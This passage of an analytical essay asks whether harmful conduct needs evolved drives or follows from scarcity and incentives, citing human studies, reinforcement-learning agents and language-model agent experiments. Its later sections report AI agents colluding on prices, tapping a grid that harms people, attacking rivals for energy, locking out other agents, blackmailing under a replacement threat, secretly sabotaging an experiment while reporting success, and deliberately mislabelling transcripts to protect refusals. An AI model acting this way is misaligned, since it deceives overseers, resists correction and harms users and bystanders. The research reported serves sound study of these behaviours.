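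The survey scores may not measure the norms exactly. Fisman and Miguel also found more violations among diplomats from countries where people had a less favourable view of the United States, so some of them may have been showing contempt for their hosts rather than following the habits of home. Because the figures count only unpaid tickets, part of the fall may have come from diplomats who parked illegally just as often but began to pay. None of this supports an explanation based on drives, since Norwegians and Kuwaitis have the same drives. Illegal parking is also much less serious than murder, and people may give it up more easily.

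### Cheap coffee and expensive oil

If scarcity causes harm, a region should become more violent as it gets poorer and less violent as it gets richer. The economists Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas tested this in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2013), using records of Colombia's civil war from 1988 to 2005. They compared towns that grew a lot of coffee or produced oil with towns that did not, as world prices rose and fell. A guerrilla attack in one Colombian town does not change the world price of oil, but Colombia exports enough coffee to affect its price, so for coffee they used only the part of the price change that came from other exporters.

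The price of coffee fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003. Dube and Vargas estimate that this led to 18% more guerrilla attacks and 31% more paramilitary attacks in the average coffee-growing town than in a town without coffee, as the scarcity view predicts. The pattern for oil was the opposite, with paramilitary attacks increasing in oil-producing towns as the price rose.

Coffee and oil prices affect violence differently because the money goes to different people. Growing and picking coffee takes many workers, so when its price falls, wages fall too. Oil production employs few workers, and a higher price mostly enriches local governments, which armed groups can rob or extort. Suppose a man earns 10 a day picking coffee and an armed group can offer him 8. He stays on the farm. If the coffee price collapses and his wage drops to 6, he joins the group, although it is no richer than before. Economists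 call this the *opportunity cost* effect, because he now gives up less by fighting. Now suppose his wage stays at 10 but the oil price doubles, and the group can take enough from the town's budget to offer him 12. He joins in this case too, because the group has more to take. Dube and Vargas call this the *rapacity* effect.

A higher coffee price also makes farms more worth robbing, but the wage effect was evidently stronger. Dube and Vargas found a similar split among other goods, with higher prices for farm products tending to reduce violence and higher prices for coal and gold tending to increase it. They also found that coffee workers' wages fell when the coffee price fell and that oil towns' revenues rose when the oil price rose, which is consistent with the explanation. A rival explanation is that ruined coffee farmers turned to coca, which attracts armed groups for other reasons, but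 the coffee result remained after Dube and Vargas accounted for coca growing.

Oil money can also count as scarce, because there is never enough of it for every group that wants it, and the definition used here covers what agents seek as well as what they need. But if scarcity includes both a collapse in income and a windfall, it no longer predicts whether violence will rise or fall. Fearon's framework does better, since it compares the value of the prize with what people would lose by fighting for it. People have more reason to fight when poverty leaves them little to lose or when there is wealth they can seize. A rich region can therefore be more dangerous than a poor one if its wealth is easy to take and few people earn a living from it.

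The higher stakes also help explain why Dube and Vargas found much larger effects than Huber's teams did in their online contests. But Colombia already had guerrillas and paramilitaries looking for recruits and money, so the price changes shifted the amount of violence within an existing war. In a country at peace, the same fall in coffee prices might have caused hardship without any killing.

### Opportunity, cost and habit

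Some institutions change what people are able to do. A gang member in prison cannot shoot anyone in the street, and an Enga clan with bows could not kill as many people as one with rifles. Others change the expected penalty for harm, which is roughly the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size. Diplomats in New York faced the same parking fines as anyone else, but their expected penalty was zero because they had no chance of having to pay. Courts can also reduce what people lose by holding back. An Enga clan that accepted pigs as compensation for a dead kinsman no longer had to start a war to prove its strength.

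When the opportunities for harmful conduct or its consequences for the offender change, behavior changes quickly and can change back just as quickly. Habits change more slowly. The prairie hockey players behaved differently on the ice about a century after the period that seems to have caused the difference. Yet Restrepo found that inherited codes often mattered less as players gained experience in the league. A habit of violence may fade during one person's career after he leaves the community that taught it, but still last for generations in a community that keeps teaching it to children.

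Some features of violence hardly changed. Eisner found that the age and sex of serious offenders stayed much the same for centuries, with young men always prominent. This fits an inherited difference in readiness to fight, although societies also treated young men differently from everyone else throughout that time. Killings within families also declined far less than other killings. In thirteenth-century England, the homicide rate was about 22 per 100,000 people, and relatives committed about 5% of killings, or 1.1 per 100,000. By the 1850s and 1860s, the rate was 1.0 and relatives committed 55% of killings, or about 0.55 per 100,000. Family killings had halved, while all other killings had fallen from about 21 per 100,000 to less than 0.5. Medieval courts may have missed many deaths at home, in which case family killings fell further. The smaller decline still makes sense, because police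 and courts mainly offered men another way to settle quarrels with neighbours and strangers, and had much less influence over what happened inside a house.

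## What reward-trained agents do when resources run short

Enga fighters, Colombian guerrillas and United Nations diplomats all have human drives. Reward-trained agents have no evolutionary history and are not trained on human writing, so studying them can show whether harmful conduct requires either.

A reward-trained agent starts by acting at random. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it gradually learns to favour actions that lead to high total reward. In *Q-learning*, a common method, the agent estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each state. After acting, it moves that estimate part of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose the estimate is 4, the reward is 1 and the best next action is worth 5. If the agent discounts the future by a tenth per step and moves its estimate a tenth of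 the way each time, the new estimate is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 5) = 4.15. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random in case it is better.

### A beam that earns nothing

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, 2017) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. Two agents shared a grid world where eating an apple earned a reward of 1 and a new one grew after a delay. Each agent could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earned no reward, so an agent's only reason to fire was to have the apples to itself.

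Leibo and colleagues measured aggressiveness by how often the two agents fired while both were in the game. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or when a hit removed the rival for longer.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Each agent can eat at most one apple a step, and the two split new apples equally. Removing the rival takes two steps, during which the attacker eats nothing, and the rival then stays away for ten steps.

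| Apples per step | Each agent's share | Apples gained while the rival is away | Apples lost while attacking | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

With two apples a step, both agents already eat as fast as they can, so an attacker gains nothing and loses two apples. With one apple a step, the attacker gives up half an apple in each of two steps, then eats a whole apple instead of half in each of the ten steps the rival is away. It gains five apples and loses one. If the rival stayed away for only two steps, the attacker would break even.

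Patient agents attacked more than impatient ones, because the loss from an attack comes before the gain. In the one-apple case, an agent that halved the value of an apple for every step it had to wait would put the loss at 0.75 and the gain at about 0.25. But where apples grew faster than an agent could collect them, even patient agents did not learn to attack. Patience and scarcity therefore interact, as the agent and the drought do in the well example.

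Leibo and colleagues also matched agents trained in peaceful conditions against agents trained in harsh ones. Where the results formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. An attacker did better than a peaceful agent against a peaceful rival, an advantage game theorists call greed. An attacker also did better than a peaceful agent against another attacker, because two attackers take turns removing each other and each gets some time alone with the apples. Game theorists call this second advantage fear. Both terms refer to differences between payoffs, not feelings. Greed and fear resemble Hobbes's competition and distrust, but nothing in the game corresponds to glory.

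Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) reported in *Understanding Agent Cooperation* that agents with larger neural networks attacked rivals more in an apple-collecting game, at every level of scarcity, because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples. In a second game, two wolves chased prey and received more reward if both were near it when it was caught. Larger networks cooperated more in this game because hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. LeCun and Zador can fairly cite the wolves as evidence that greater ability does not itself bring hostility, but greater ability did make attacks more common where attacking was advantageous.

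### Twelve agents in one orchard

In the first apple game, the agents could not permanently use up the supply. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which they could. An apple had a 10% chance per step of growing back if more than four others were nearby, a 1% chance if there were one or two, and no chance if there were none. A single agent on a small map learned to harvest without destroying its supply.

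Twelve agents sharing a larger map did much worse. For about 900 rounds, they got better at finding apples and stopped using the beam, which had brought them no benefit. Then they became so efficient that they stripped the orchard, and at the lowest point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random. About 600 rounds later, the harvest began to recover because the agents had learned that removing a rival when apples were scarce left more for themselves. With further training, they also attacked when apples were more plentiful.

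The fighting protected the orchard by reducing the number of agents harvesting at once, and the total harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level. In a version without the beam, the agents depleted the apples much more. Late in training, attackers did better than non-attackers however many others attacked, so no agent had a reason to stop. Yet the group would have collected the most apples if only five of the twelve agents had attacked.

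When Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one agent, that agent kept the others out of a small territory, harvested there sustainably and collected more than they did. The other eleven generally ruined the rest of the map. Harvests became more unequal on maps where walls made a region easy to defend. The fishers in Ostrom's Turkish fishery also avoided a free-for-all by controlling who could use which spot, but they assigned the spots by drawing lots. The agents had no way to bargain, make promises or appeal to an official.

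Newer work shows that the recovery depends on how the agents learn. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, used the 2017 learning method and reproduced both the overharvesting and the later recovery through fighting. With PPO, which researchers now use more often, agents also stripped the orchard but never recovered, however long they trained.

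Caftory and colleagues then changed the reward in the same orchard. They trained a model to score individual actions by comparing whole rounds on how well the group had done. In one version, the model learned to give less reward for eating an apple with no others nearby. PPO agents trained on the new scores avoided the collapse. This first of the two tests shows that the agent's goal has a large effect. However, it covers only one game, and the model also learned from rounds before the collapse, which may have helped separately.

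Agents can fight even when their rewards include concern for others. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) describes a variant of the apple game in which agents had social preferences built into their rewards. One version, with a setting that encouraged less exploration, collapsed into beam fights. Frequent firing is not always selfish, either. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) describes agents whose reward depended partly on their neighbours' harvests. Some fired often at agents that were depleting their group's apples, even though this reduced their own harvest. Counting shots would group them with agents that fire to rob others, although their firing was more protective.

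### Programs that set prices

In the apple games, rivals harm one another, but rivals that cooperate can also harm outsiders. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two Q-learning programs set prices for competing firms. Each program could choose among 15 prices, remembered both firms' last prices and received its firm's profit as its reward. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate. In a typical setting, their pricing stabilized after about 850,000 periods. Across the settings tested, average profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

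When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to high prices. They interpreted the temporary price cut as punishment for the undercutting. Their other results supported this: programs with no memory, which could not punish, priced almost competitively, and so did programs that gave little weight to the future. If the interpretation is right, the programs had learned to collude. Customers lose money when rivals cooperate in this way and are better off when they compete, the reverse of what happened on Alexander's polluted lake.

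Economists have since questioned whether the programs learned to punish. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes genuine collusion, in which punishment keeps prices high, from spurious collusion, in which the programs fail to find a profitable price cut. It cites Abada and Lambin, who attribute spurious collusion to poor exploration. A survey, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), reports simulations in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude.

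The most detailed test comes from Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs, stopped the learning and examined what each pair would do. With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.93, and the average pair charged about 1.78. As in the original experiment, a single price cut usually did not pay. But several results count against deliberate punishment:

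- When one program had to raise its price, the other usually responded with a cut, just as it did after being undercut.
- Faced with a partner that would keep prices high until someone undercut it, 77% of the programs undercut it within four periods.
- A program that planned the best response to its partner could have earned 17.5% more on average.
- When programs from different pairs met, their prices fell most of the way to the competitive level.

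Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stayed high because the programs never tried the plans that would have been profitable. Five pairs trained under rules closer to the original ones missed a smaller gain, 10.4%. Other kinds of program may do better. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced learners reached high prices much faster in some runs, and that in those runs each program's strategy was the best response to the other's.

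Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found two kinds of collusion in a simulated financial market. Their trading programs had private information about an asset and earned more than they would have under competition. When others did little random trading and many investors paid little attention to information, the programs sustained these profits by punishing rivals that traded too aggressively. Under other conditions, the profits came from a learning bias. A program that loses money on an aggressive trade through bad luck may abandon that strategy for good, and if all the programs do so, they all trade less aggressively.

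Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how programs can collude without an agreement or do wrong without intent. This is a reasonable objection to the word "collusion", and it matters for deciding whom to blame, but other traders may still lose money. Spurious collusion is also a problem for the structural argument, because the programs' incentives favoured undercutting and they did not learn to undercut. Harm can therefore come from poor learning as well as from drives or incentives.

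### Is the reward a drive?

The agents in the apple game fought over food without any reward for rank, revenge or hitting anyone, whereas LeCun and Zador blame a wish to dominate. A defender of LeCun and Zador could say that the game's designers gave the agents an appetite. The reward does resemble hunger, since it comes before any reasoning about means. But if a reward for apples counts as a drive, so does the well controller's moisture target, and leaving out evolved instincts offers much less protection.

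Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) removed the reward altogether in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*. They simulated populations of more than 60,000 agents that had to gather resources to survive and make slightly altered copies of themselves. An agent could kill others in front of it and eat what they had been carrying. In the largest worlds, agents that could see attacked in about 1.5% of their actions and killed about 0.73 others per attack, while blind agents attacked in 6.5% and killed 0.24. An agent choosing at random with equal odds among its nine actions would attack 11% of the time, so the sighted agents had evolved to attack rarely but accurately.

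Bejjani's agents had no biology, but they underwent selection, which LeCun and Zador regard as the source of harmful conduct. The simulation therefore supports Hendrycks's claim that selection in software can produce such conduct, but it doesn't show that harm can arise without selection. Selection can also change what agents find rewarding. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), fewer simulated prey evolved a fear of predators when food was plentiful, and more evolved a preference for being alone when food was scarce.

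Another objection is that the designers gave the agents a weapon. The beam was one of only eight actions, so an agent acting at random would fire it about once every eight steps. Agents could not offer to share, and firing carried no penalty. These conditions made attacking easier to learn than it would be in most real settings. Yet having the beam was not enough to cause attacks, since Perolat's agents stopped using it while apples were plentiful. They could also ruin the orchard just by eating. The pricing programs had no harmful action available and could only choose prices from a list.

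"Aggressiveness" is also a misleading word for a count of shots. No agent suffered when a beam hit it, and none needed to understand that its rival had interests. Conduct can be harmful without malice but not without a victim, so the apple games are models of robbery rather than cases of it. They do show that a goal, a scarce resource and an opportunity to exclude a rival can together be enough to produce this behavior, without instincts or training on human text.

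These experiments do not establish how common such conduct would be among more capable machines, which might foresee the ruin of the orchard and negotiate beforehand. They also don't fairly test the modest version of LeCun and Zador's view, which is that a machine will stop once it has what its task requires. These agents earned another point for every apple they ate, so they never had enough. A fairer experiment would reward only each agent's first 50 apples in a round of 1,000 steps. With one apple growing per step, both agents could easily collect 50, and neither would have a reason to attack except to finish sooner.

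## How language-model agents respond to scarcity, rivalry and threat

An experimenter can tell a language-model agent how much of a resource it needs and whom it will hurt by taking more, and then see what it does once it has enough, which the apple games did not test. Because these agents learned from human writing, experiments on them cannot show whether harm requires evolved drives. But researchers can restart the same model with a different supply, rival or threat and compare what it does.

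### More power than they needed

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) put four copies of one model in a simulated building for 13 turns. Each copy used one unit of power per turn and needed about 12.5 to last to the end. It could draw on a shared battery, accept power from another copy, or tap the city grid for 10 units at a time. The researchers warned the copies in the prompt that the grid powered hospitals and homes and that tapping it "directly harms humans".

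Each agent began with 30 units in the abundant condition and 15 in the moderate condition, so none needed more. In the scarce condition, each began with 10 and the battery held another 10, just enough if each of the four took 2.5. Mohammadi and Yavari ran 11 models ten times in each condition. The table gives the average number of times the four agents tapped the grid per run.

| Model | Abundant | Moderate | Scarce | Agents surviving scarcity |
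|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 50% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 92.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 97.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
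| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |

Averaged over all 11 models, taps rose from 11.2 per run in abundance to 14.4 in scarcity. Models differed far more from one another, ranging from 0 to 26.6 taps per run even in abundance. Scarcity also affected models differently, adding 11.6 taps for Qwen 2.5 72B and none for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Mohammadi and Yavari found that supply made a statistically significant difference to five of the models. If scarcity by itself produced harm in every agent, the other six should have changed too.

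Agents sometimes seem to have tapped the grid because they misjudged how much power they needed. In one log, a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent with 16 units of power and at most nine turns left called this "dangerously low" and tapped the grid, although it already had enough to finish. The prompt may have encouraged hoarding, because it made survival the agent's "primary goal". The harm came partly from poor reasoning about the incentives, as it did with the pricing programs that never found a profitable price cut.

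The models that avoided harming people by leaving the grid alone did badly in the scarce condition. More than half of the Claude 3.5 Haiku agents shut down, though the battery could have kept all four running. An agent could draw up to 5 units at once, so two agents could empty the battery before the others reached it. Agents of most models almost never gave each other power.

### Killing for energy

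In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave their agents no goal. The agents moved around a grid modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures competing for food. Moving used 2 units of energy and standing still used 1, and an agent that ran out died. The researchers explained these rules in the prompt and told the agents that they could share energy, reproduce, or "attack and kill" others to take theirs.

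Masumori and Ikegami ran a simulation of 1,000 steps with up to 60 agents and energy that grew back. Only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked other agents, and GPT-4o also shared a great deal. They then put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other source. An agent that stood still would last 20 steps, and one that killed its neighbour straight away could last nearly twice as long. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

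All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per model, so 83.3% probably means five out of six. Besides the difference in supply, the second setting had only two agents, placed next to each other, with nothing to find by exploring. The attacks there fit the scarcity view, but we cannot tell how much of the increase came from scarcity.

*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes a simulation that tested several levels of pressure and produced the opposite pattern. Sixteen agents had to pay a survival cost each turn. Two runs at a cost of 2 had 76 and 85 attacks, while a run at a cost of 6 had 39. Trades peaked at 29 at a cost of 5, compared with 11 and 12 at the lowest cost. However, only one of the 16 agents survived at a cost of 6, so the number of attacks per living agent may not have fallen. Most levels had only one run, so chance could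 also explain much of the pattern.

### Paying to think

In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), agents' survival depended on how much computing they used. Five agents, each running on a different small model, earned energy by answering exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units. They used energy for every token (a word or part of a word) they produced. Each reply used 0.015 × the number of tokens × the square root of the model's size in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). A 2,000-token reply used about 60 units for a 4-billion-parameter model and about 90 for a 9-billion-parameter model. An agent that ran out of energy shut down until another agent donated some to it.

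Agents prompted to maximise their own energy never donated. When they were prompted to maximise the group's total, an agent running on Gemma4-E4B, one of the smallest models, spent 29% of its turns donating. Nearly all donations in the group went to the two largest models. The largest, Qwen3.5-9B, stayed active for 10.4 of the 30 rounds on average instead of 5.2. But the Gemma agent shut down in two of the five runs, which never happened when it was prompted to maximise its own energy.

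Here, a goal set by a prompt counts as part of the agent, so this comparison changes the agent but not the situation. Hansen and colleagues also changed the situation by halving the number of available questions. The three smallest agents stayed active for all 30 rounds even then when working for themselves, so the shortage did not threaten them much.

In another version, an agent could spend 10 units to make a question worthless to everyone. Only one agent did so, four times, and only when working for itself. Sabotage used up a turn and brought the saboteur no energy, so an agent that wanted only energy had little reason to choose it, while an agent that wanted to outrank its rivals did have a reason. The result fits the structural argument and shows no sign that the agents wanted rank, but it is weak evidence because there were only five runs and the models were so small. Agents working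 for themselves did give more self-serving advice. They more often recommended the same question to several rivals while avoiding it themselves, and rivals who answered the same question correctly had to split the reward.

### A year of selling snacks

The prompts in these simulations mention death or shutdown. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) uses a more ordinary setting, in which agents ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year and could email one another. Their instructions were to make a profit and neither encouraged nor prohibited lying or price-fixing. Across 20 runs with 13 models, 12.6% of 2,583 emails contained a threat, manipulation, a proposal to fix prices or a false statement of fact.

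An agent whose stock was in the lowest quarter for its run had 1.58 times the usual odds of sending such an email. For an agent with a 10% chance, that would raise it to about 15%. The odds were 1.65 times as high if the same rival had sent the agent a misaligned email among its last five. Falling revenue made no detectable difference. This could be because an agent short of stock depends on its rivals for supplies, while one short of revenue may have no use for them.

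The evidence that agents respond to others' misconduct with their own is stronger than the evidence that low stock leads to misconduct. When models from two other developers classified the emails, the effect of low stock shrank to 1.36 and 1.31 times the usual odds and was no longer statistically significant. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false statements, many of which may have been mistakes. Li and colleagues could check the agents' summarised reasoning behind 131 of these emails and found no stated intent to deceive. They also did not assign shortages at random, so an agent that managed its business badly may have both run out of stock and lost track of what it had paid.

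### Three agents, one program

Agents can sometimes share a scarce resource, but some rivals have goals that cannot all succeed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes such a case, in which researchers told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The copies worked on separate computers but could access the machine that held the program, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

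Every model tested got into what Anthropic calls a "turf war". Each agent found that something kept undoing its work and soon concluded that someone was obstructing it on purpose. Agents then locked one another out, shut down one another's programs and disguised their own.

The mistake is understandable because the agents could at first see only the damage, which is the same whether a rival replaces their program under orders or to obstruct them. Retaliation then created the hostility they had suspected, much as in the security dilemma between states. Anthropic also blames the agents' failure to consider what the others were trying to do, which was worst in the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. When agents worked out that their rivals simply had conflicting orders, they often apologised, removed their hostile code and asked for a human to decide.

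Each run ended in one of four ways: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the conflict was still going when time ran out. Most runs with the two older models ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

But in some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 that ended in a truce, one agent first locked the others out and later reversed the lockout. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and can act forcefully sooner. This supports LeCun and Zador's claim that intelligence and the tendency to dominate are separate, but it also shows that an agent can use its intelligence to win a conflict that was never its goal.

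In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the matter with a speed contest between the three versions, much as rivals can hold a lottery for a prize they cannot divide. Powell points out that the loser of such a lottery may start a war afterwards. Here the losers kept their promise and gave way, even though the agent programming in Rust had looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust.

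A blog post, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, points out that two of the three users in such a run did not get the program they asked for. The post also notes that the researchers created the conflict and gave the agents full control of the machine, so the 98% figure does not show how such conflicts would end in ordinary use, or how often they would arise. We also can't tell which feature of the situation contributed most to the fighting without a version in which the agents lacked that control or could talk from the start.

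### Prices and a crowded queue

Anthropic varied the situation in a pricing game. Three to eight agents bought the same product at a wholesale price of 10 and resold it, each trying to maximise its own profit. In the standard theory of this game, a seller who charges slightly less than the others takes their customers, so competition should push the price down towards 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

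Even without any direct channel, the agents read one another's prices on a public board and matched them to the penny, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Matching alone is weak evidence of collusion, since fully competitive sellers would also charge the same price. How far the price stayed above 10 is better evidence. Calvano's earlier pricing programs settled on high prices only after long trial and error, while the language-model agents could explain the advantage of high prices in their first message, presumably because people have written so much about price wars.

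Agents in another of Anthropic's experiments had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. Without any hostility or agreement, they flooded it with requests, writing programs that tried to get a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Like the farmers on Alexander's lake, each agent had reason to do what ruined the system for all of them. The agents were copies of one model and nearly all chose the same tactic, which made the problem worse. A crowd of people would probably have included some who waited or gave up. A limit on requests per agent would have changed the situation without requiring any of them to become less greedy.

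### Threats of replacement

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, the best-known study of how models respond to a threat. Models from several developers handled email at a fictional company and could read its messages. According to *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a later study of how AI agents cover up crimes, in many runs the agent defended its original goal against both the company and its own possible replacement, sometimes by blackmail. In a scenario its designers called "highly improbable", an executive was trapped in a room running out of oxygen, and the agent often failed to report the emergency.

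The 2025 study separately varied whether the company's plans conflicted with the agent's goal and whether the company was about to replace the agent. Some versions had both features and some had neither. With neither, the models went on handling the email. Either feature alone led some models to harmful conduct. Each comparison used the same model, so its disposition alone cannot explain the difference, though some models needed less provocation than others.

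The effect of the replacement threat alone could come from a fear of death learned from human text or from an instrumental motive. An experiment by Masumori and Ikegami has the same ambiguity. They told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a deadly poison zone. GPT-4o set out for the treasure in every trial when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when it had to cross the poison. It may have avoided death for its own sake, or because it reasoned that dying would stop it from fetching the treasure. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro set out every time, even when they had to cross the poison.

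### One sentence about consequences

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) followed up the 2025 study with newer models and new scenarios. In one scenario, managers at a fictional AI company had overruled an agent's objection to an experiment on another model. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. In one of those 11 runs, it disabled the experiment and reported a success. Ten of the 12 models never interfered in secret, though most of those ten sometimes blocked or altered the work and told the team.

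In that scenario, Gemini was defending another model's ability to refuse further training, and nobody was threatening Gemini itself. This is much like the French version of Milgram's experiment, in which agreeable people did harm through a trait that is usually good. But the comparison was between models in a single situation, so it doesn't show which detail of the scenario mattered.

A second experiment, by Lynch and colleagues, tested this much more directly. Models judged 18 transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction, for example to help maintain a surveillance system. They had to say whether that model had complied, and the correct answer was always no. Two versions of the prompt included a sentence on how the developer would use the answer. In one, a "non-compliant" label would help train future models not to refuse. In the other, the developer would penalize "compliant"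 labels instead, so the correct answer would help preserve the refusals. A third version left the sentence out.

| Judge | Correct label discourages refusals | No stated consequence | Correct label protects refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% wrong | 27.8% wrong | 16.7% wrong |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% wrong | – | 3.3% wrong |

The transcripts and the correct answers were identical in every column, so the sentence about consequences caused the change. The judges' written reasoning often showed that they knew the model had refused. When Lynch and colleagues let judges decline to answer, most Claude judges usually did, but they still gave the wrong label in 4.4% to 26.7% of calls. Models from other developers gave far fewer wrong labels. But the researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so the difference doesn't show that other models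 would be honest when their own values were at stake.

The threat here was to a kind of behaviour the judge favoured. A false label deceived the people relying on it. Fear of shutdown would not explain the false label well, since the label did not affect whether the judge kept running.

The follow-up also found harmful conduct without any threat. A fictional company founder asked an agent to help close his business and then to tidy records that revealed a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In one run, GPT-5.5 removed the payment from a spreadsheet but refused a later request to invent the board's approval for it. As in Milgram's experiments, a series of ordinary requests led the agent further than a plainly dishonest request did.

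### Did the models suspect a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual in order to pass, or it may do what the story seems to call for. Lynch and colleagues report evidence of the first effect. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, its rate of blackmail in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. The suppression could have had other effects on the model, but the result suggests that models can be less safe than their test results indicate.

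Suspicion of being tested did not clearly explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's secret sabotage. It sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it said it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 where it did not. With so few runs, this comparison cannot rule out a moderate effect in either direction. A model can also suspect a test without saying so.

Role-play is a more serious problem for the survival simulations. When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to their prompt, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7%. They take this as a sign that the earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. But their standard prompt already encouraged the model to act like a living creature. In it, they listed the agent's parent and descendants, told the agent it would die without energy, and asked it to describe its "thoughts and feelings". The extra sentence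 may simply have given the model a different role. If each rate comes from six trials, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time. Masumori and Ikegami did find that milder words than "kill" led to similar behaviour.

A few words in the instructions can also make an agent gentler. After an agent tapped the grid, Mohammadi and Yavari added a line to its instructions saying that it felt "a strong sense of guilt". They added similar messages about satisfaction after it cooperated. In the scarce condition, these messages together cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's taps from 36.0 per run to 8.2. The model acted on a description of a guilty agent, without having acquired a biological capacity for guilt. This responsiveness is useful for safety, but it makes it hard to say what the model would do by nature.

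Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers relied on impressive anecdotes until the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers risk the same mistake. In one test they discuss, researchers told the model to achieve its goal and added that "Nothing else matters". A model that then breaks a rule may be following its instructions rather than revealing a hidden motive.

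These objections affect explanations of harmful conduct more than the conduct itself. An agent that locks out its rivals because it was trained on many stories about rivalry still harms them. Lynch and colleagues also describe at least one case outside the laboratory, in which the maintainer of a software library rejected an autonomous agent's contribution and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

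### Which results hold up, and a better experiment

The labelling experiment withstands the objections best. The judges could have suspected a test in every version and had the same role throughout, so neither fact explains why reversing one sentence reversed so many answers. The sentence itself may have made some judges more suspicious, but even then the situation would have changed their conduct. The crowded queue result also holds up well, because it involved no dramatic story and no motive beyond finishing a job. The finding that agents with incompatible orders can end up in a fight holds up too, but the rates at which the fights ended do not.

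The evidence that scarcity increases harmful conduct is weaker. Scarcity increased harm in some models, left others unchanged, and coincided with fewer attacks in one small simulation. The evidence that models have a survival instinct is weaker still, because their prompts either gave them the goal of surviving or used the language of life and death.

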